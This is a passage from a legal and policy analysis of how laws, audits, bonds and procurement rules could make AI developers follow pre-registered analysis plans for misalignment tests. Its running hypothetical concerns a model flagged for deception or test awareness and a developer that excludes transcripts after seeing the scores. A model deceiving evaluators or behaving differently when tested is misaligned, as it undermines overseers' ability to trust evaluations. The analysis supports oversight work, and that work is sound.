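| California's SB 53 | False statements, missing reports, breach of the developer's own safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No reported penalty | Yes, if the framework contains the plan |
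| New York's RAISE Act | False statements and reporting failures, under rules modelled on California's | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force | Probably, if the framework contains the plan |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar, plus failure to obtain a yearly audit | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force | Probably, if the framework contains the plan |
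| EU AI Act | Intentional or negligent breach, or misleading answers to the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No reported fine | Possibly |
| US consumer-protection law | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually no fine until a company breaks an order | Used against smaller AI companies | Doubtful |
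| US securities law | Misleading investors knowingly or recklessly | Regulators, prosecutors and investors | Investors' losses, plus fines | Used against smaller companies over AI claims | Rarely |

### Putting the plan into a California framework

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

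*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, lists misleading statements and breaches of the framework as separate violations. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers only the statements. So if the framework contains the plan, a developer that departs from the plan and publishes a candid report can't escape liability by showing that it believed its own explanation. A court could still consider sincerity when deciding how severe the violation was. No court appears to have tested this reading.

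Including the plan in the framework would also affect what the developer must publish. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. A test outside the framework might not appear in that summary.

SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the developer should explain why a deception test belongs in one. It could say that a deceptive model might evade its developer's control, which is one of the routes to catastrophe the law lists. The developer could also keep the test scenarios secret, because the law permits redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. It could publish the limit of 35 flags and the exclusion rules in full,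 but only a hash of the scenarios.

The biggest loophole is that a developer can change its framework at any time and then has 30 days to publish a material change with its reasons. It could find the 52 flags on Monday, add an exclusion rule on Tuesday, release the model on Friday and publish the new rule weeks later. To prevent this, the framework could require 30 days' public notice before any change to a plan takes effect, and never allow a change to apply to existing data. Changes to that provision would need the same notice.

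Developers also decide how much to promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, considers it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the new one provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". SB 53's penalty for non-compliance probably applies only to the new framework. OpenAI could probably depart from the older one openly, but falsely claiming to have followed it would still violate SB 53.

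Vague wording causes similar trouble. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI broke California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. A rule such as "more than 35 flags" would leave much less room for dispute.

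Even a clear breach would cost the developer little. Amendments to the bill reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. If the developer broke its framework, misstated its compliance and published a deficient report, it would pay at most $3 million for the three violations, or 1.5% of the $200 million it hoped to save. The law doesn't define a single violation, so the attorney general could try to count each dropped transcript separately, but a court would probably consider the resulting $400 million penalty disproportionate.

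### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the resulting amendments brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

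The argument about frameworks should therefore apply in much the same way in New York. One difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking authority, which might let the state demand more precise plans. But the final law omits the outside audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

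Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of leading AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026) and will see unredacted material (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Their reports must address whether the company substantially complied or materially deviated (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

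If a developer's framework contained its analysis plan, an Illinois auditor would have to look for deviations from it. The auditor could still dismiss the exclusion of the 400 transcripts as immaterial, unless the framework defined any undeclared exclusion as material. Developers will choose and pay the auditors, although the fee can't depend on the findings. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are yearly, an auditor might not find a deviation until long after the developer had replaced the model.

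### The EU's larger fines

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover, the limit would be $1.2 billion. A fine of that size would deter that developer even if the chance of detection were only 20%. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, so the actual fine could be far smaller.

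To fine a developer under the EU AI Act, the European Commission has to show only negligence. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't directly require them to follow their own analysis plans. If a developer had included its plan in the framework it submitted under the EU's code of practice, departing from the plan would be evidence that its evaluation was inadequate. The developer could reply that its revised analysis was better, and the Commission would then have to judge the science.

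The developer would be in more trouble if the Commission formally requested all 2,000 transcripts and received only 1,600. Supplying incomplete or misleading information in response to such a request is itself an offence, whatever the developer believed about the other 400.

### Misleading customers and investors

American consumer-protection law offers a good precedent for treating a safety framework as a promise. The FTC has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deceiving customers. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

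The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and can then seek about $53,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook's violations could add up to a very large sum because it had hundreds of millions of users, but a developer that misreports one test might commit only one violation.

The FTC has used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was 53% accurate in a test. The false report resembles that case, but the candid report is harder to challenge because anyone who reads it learns about the exclusions. The FTC would have to argue that customers had chosen the model because of the earlier promise to follow the plan. It may also be unwilling to bring such a case. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against the AI writing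 company Rytr, reasoning that the order burdened innovation.

The FTC can also demand information from companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. A similar order could ask developers how many versions of each misalignment test they had run, which would help expose abandoned analyses.

Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in securities law, bans false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, including those who buy shares in private companies. Investors can sue for their losses, and prosecutors can seek criminal fines of up to $25 million from a company. In 2024, two investment advisers paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 in penalties for overstating their use of AI.

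Investors must prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), but a half-truth can. A developer would therefore probably be safe if it never mentioned its probe, but not if it published the partial report.

*Omnicare* (2015) comes closer to a rule against motivated interpretation. The Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in the documents for a share offering can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. If a developer wrote that it believes the 52 flags reflect test awareness, but concealed that it had written the exclusion rule after seeing the scores, investors could argue that the statement misled them. They would also have to show that one probe result mattered to the shares' value. The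 decision may soon be relevant to OpenAI, which is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner.

### What California's 2026 audit laws require

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. One of them, SB 813, explicitly excludes such a duty. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

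SB 813 will let the state designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Designated auditors may accept a reasonable market fee from the company they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest or misrepresentations.

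The other law, AB 1405, creates a register for people who audit the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that, from 2029, only registered people may conduct these audits. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, but the final law omits an earlier version's ban on taking one within 12 months after the audit.

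Checking whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework would probably count as a covered audit, so evaluators such as METR might have to register. But the new penalties apply to auditors. A developer that dropped 400 transcripts would face no sanction under either law, and could decline an audit.

### The FRONTIER Act and federal override

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after drafting the Great American AI Act. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) reported early opposition to that draft in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. In September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

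The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require yearly compliance audits of companies that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would have to describe any material deviation from the company's framework and explain the rationale for it. Neither the company nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire, in which it invested in 2025, as its auditor.

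The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess their safeguards at least every six months. A Commerce Department official could order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But companies would still choose their own verifiers instead of being assigned them at random, so a strict verifier could lose work.

The bill would require developers to comply with their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. It would ban false statements in release reports only when the developer knows they are inaccurate, but the duty to comply has no such limit. A report that departed from a plan in the framework would therefore violate the bill even if it were candid.

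Daily penalties would make the maximum penalty much larger than California's. If a court agreed that the violation continued until the developer corrected its report, the total could reach $250 million after 250 days, enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection were 80%. If the chance were 20%, penalties would have to run for 1,000 days to deter it. But the developer could argue that dropping the transcripts was a single act, completed in a day.

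The Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating the order could cost $10 million a day. A count of 52 flags would almost certainly not justify such an order. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, which would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. The government could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe only through this procedure, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

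In exchange, the bill would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Rep. Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to different rules across fifty states. Lawyers could dispute whether "new" covers SB 53 and similar existing state laws. States could still enforce general consumer-protection law, and their attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties.

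The bill would give developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, but it sets no delay for overriding state law. If that override covered SB 53, developers could spend a year without a binding duty to follow any framework.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under this draft evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but the order can't repeal them by itself.

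### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI is also subject to commitments that no other developer shares. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it restructure as a for-profit company in October 2025, they secured 20 concessions. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit can require the company to reduce risks and can halt a release.

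If OpenAI dropped 400 transcripts to avoid a costly delay, it would violate the duty to consider only the mission. But an attorney general would probably have to prove that motive in court, which is as difficult as proving that the conclusion of a candid report was insincere. The committee's power to halt a release is more useful because it removes the reward for cheating without requiring proof of intent. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays.

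The committee can act only on the information it has. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and all the other members of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board. OpenAI could strengthen the arrangement by giving the committee every registered plan before a test and the complete results before a release.

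### Contracts, bonds and insurance

A developer could agree by contract to pay a custodian if it deviated from the plan without disclosing the change. American courts generally enforce agreed damages only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss. A nonprofit custodian loses almost nothing when a developer drops transcripts from its analysis, so it would struggle to justify damages of $250 million. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, asking whether the sum is out of proportion to a party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Honest reporting of safety tests might count as such an interest, so the contract could specify English law.

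A bond would avoid the need to collect the money afterwards. The developer would deposit $250 million before the test and get it back once a custodian confirmed that it had followed the plan or disclosed every deviation. At 5% interest, a three-month deposit would cost about $3 million. The developer could still challenge the loss of its deposit as an unlawful penalty, but that challenge would be much harder if a statute required the bond. American coal companies already have to post bonds that pay for restoring the land if the companies don't. No AI developer appears to have posted a bond for a misalignment test.

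Insurers could require developers to follow registered plans as a condition of cover. They can often refuse a claim if the customer misrepresented an important fact, so a developer that lied about its tests could lose its cover. But some insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Since January 2026, standard forms from the insurance data company Verisk have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers also have little reason to worry about losses above a policy's limit, and the losses from a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model could greatly exceed any available cover.

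### Making registration a condition of purchase

Governments could refuse to buy models from developers that don't register their tests. The United States could enforce this condition through the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss. If a contract required the developer to follow its registered plans, falsely certifying that it had done so could violate the act. An insider who brings a successful case can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, whereas the federal AI whistleblower bill offers no such reward.

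Courts would ask whether the condition mattered to the government. An agency that learned about the 400 transcripts and kept buying the model would weaken its case. The act wouldn't cover a developer that disclosed the deviation, although the agency could still end the contract if the terms allowed it.

A legislature could go further and bar hospitals, banks and power companies from using a model unless its developer had registered the misalignment tests. Medical journals used the same kind of pressure when they refused to publish unregistered trials. The rule would be easy to enforce if customers only had to check a public list. The FRONTIER Act would create a list of large developers that had filed disclosure statements, but those statements cover ownership and contact details, not tests.

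To punish a deviation, the registry would have to remove the model from the list. Hospitals that relied on the model would then need time to replace it, so regulators might hesitate. They could instead bar new contracts until the developer had corrected its report and repeated the test.

### Rewards for following the plan

California considered a strong legal reward for certification but dropped it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts in injury and property damage lawsuits to presume that a developer whose model had passed certification had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

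Legislators could revive the presumption for developers that register their tests, follow the plans and disclose every deviation. Suppose a developer faces a possible $2 billion judgment and the presumption cuts its chance of losing from 10% to 5%. The protection would be worth $100 million on average, and the developer would forfeit it by hiding a result. But injured people would find it harder to win, even if the registered test had been poor. The presumption should therefore require a test that has detected the problem in a reference model known to have it.

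Regulators can also offer lighter review. The EU's code of practice, for example, exempts models from outside evaluation if they are similar to one already proven safe. The AI Office could refuse this exemption if the earlier safety finding depended on an undeclared deviation. The developer might then need outside evaluations for several later releases, which could take longer than the original delay. The Commission must also take account of a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

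Lower insurance premiums would probably have less effect. A 10% discount on a $20 million premium would save a developer $2 million. This might cover the cost of registering its tests, but the developer in the example could save $200 million by hiding a result.
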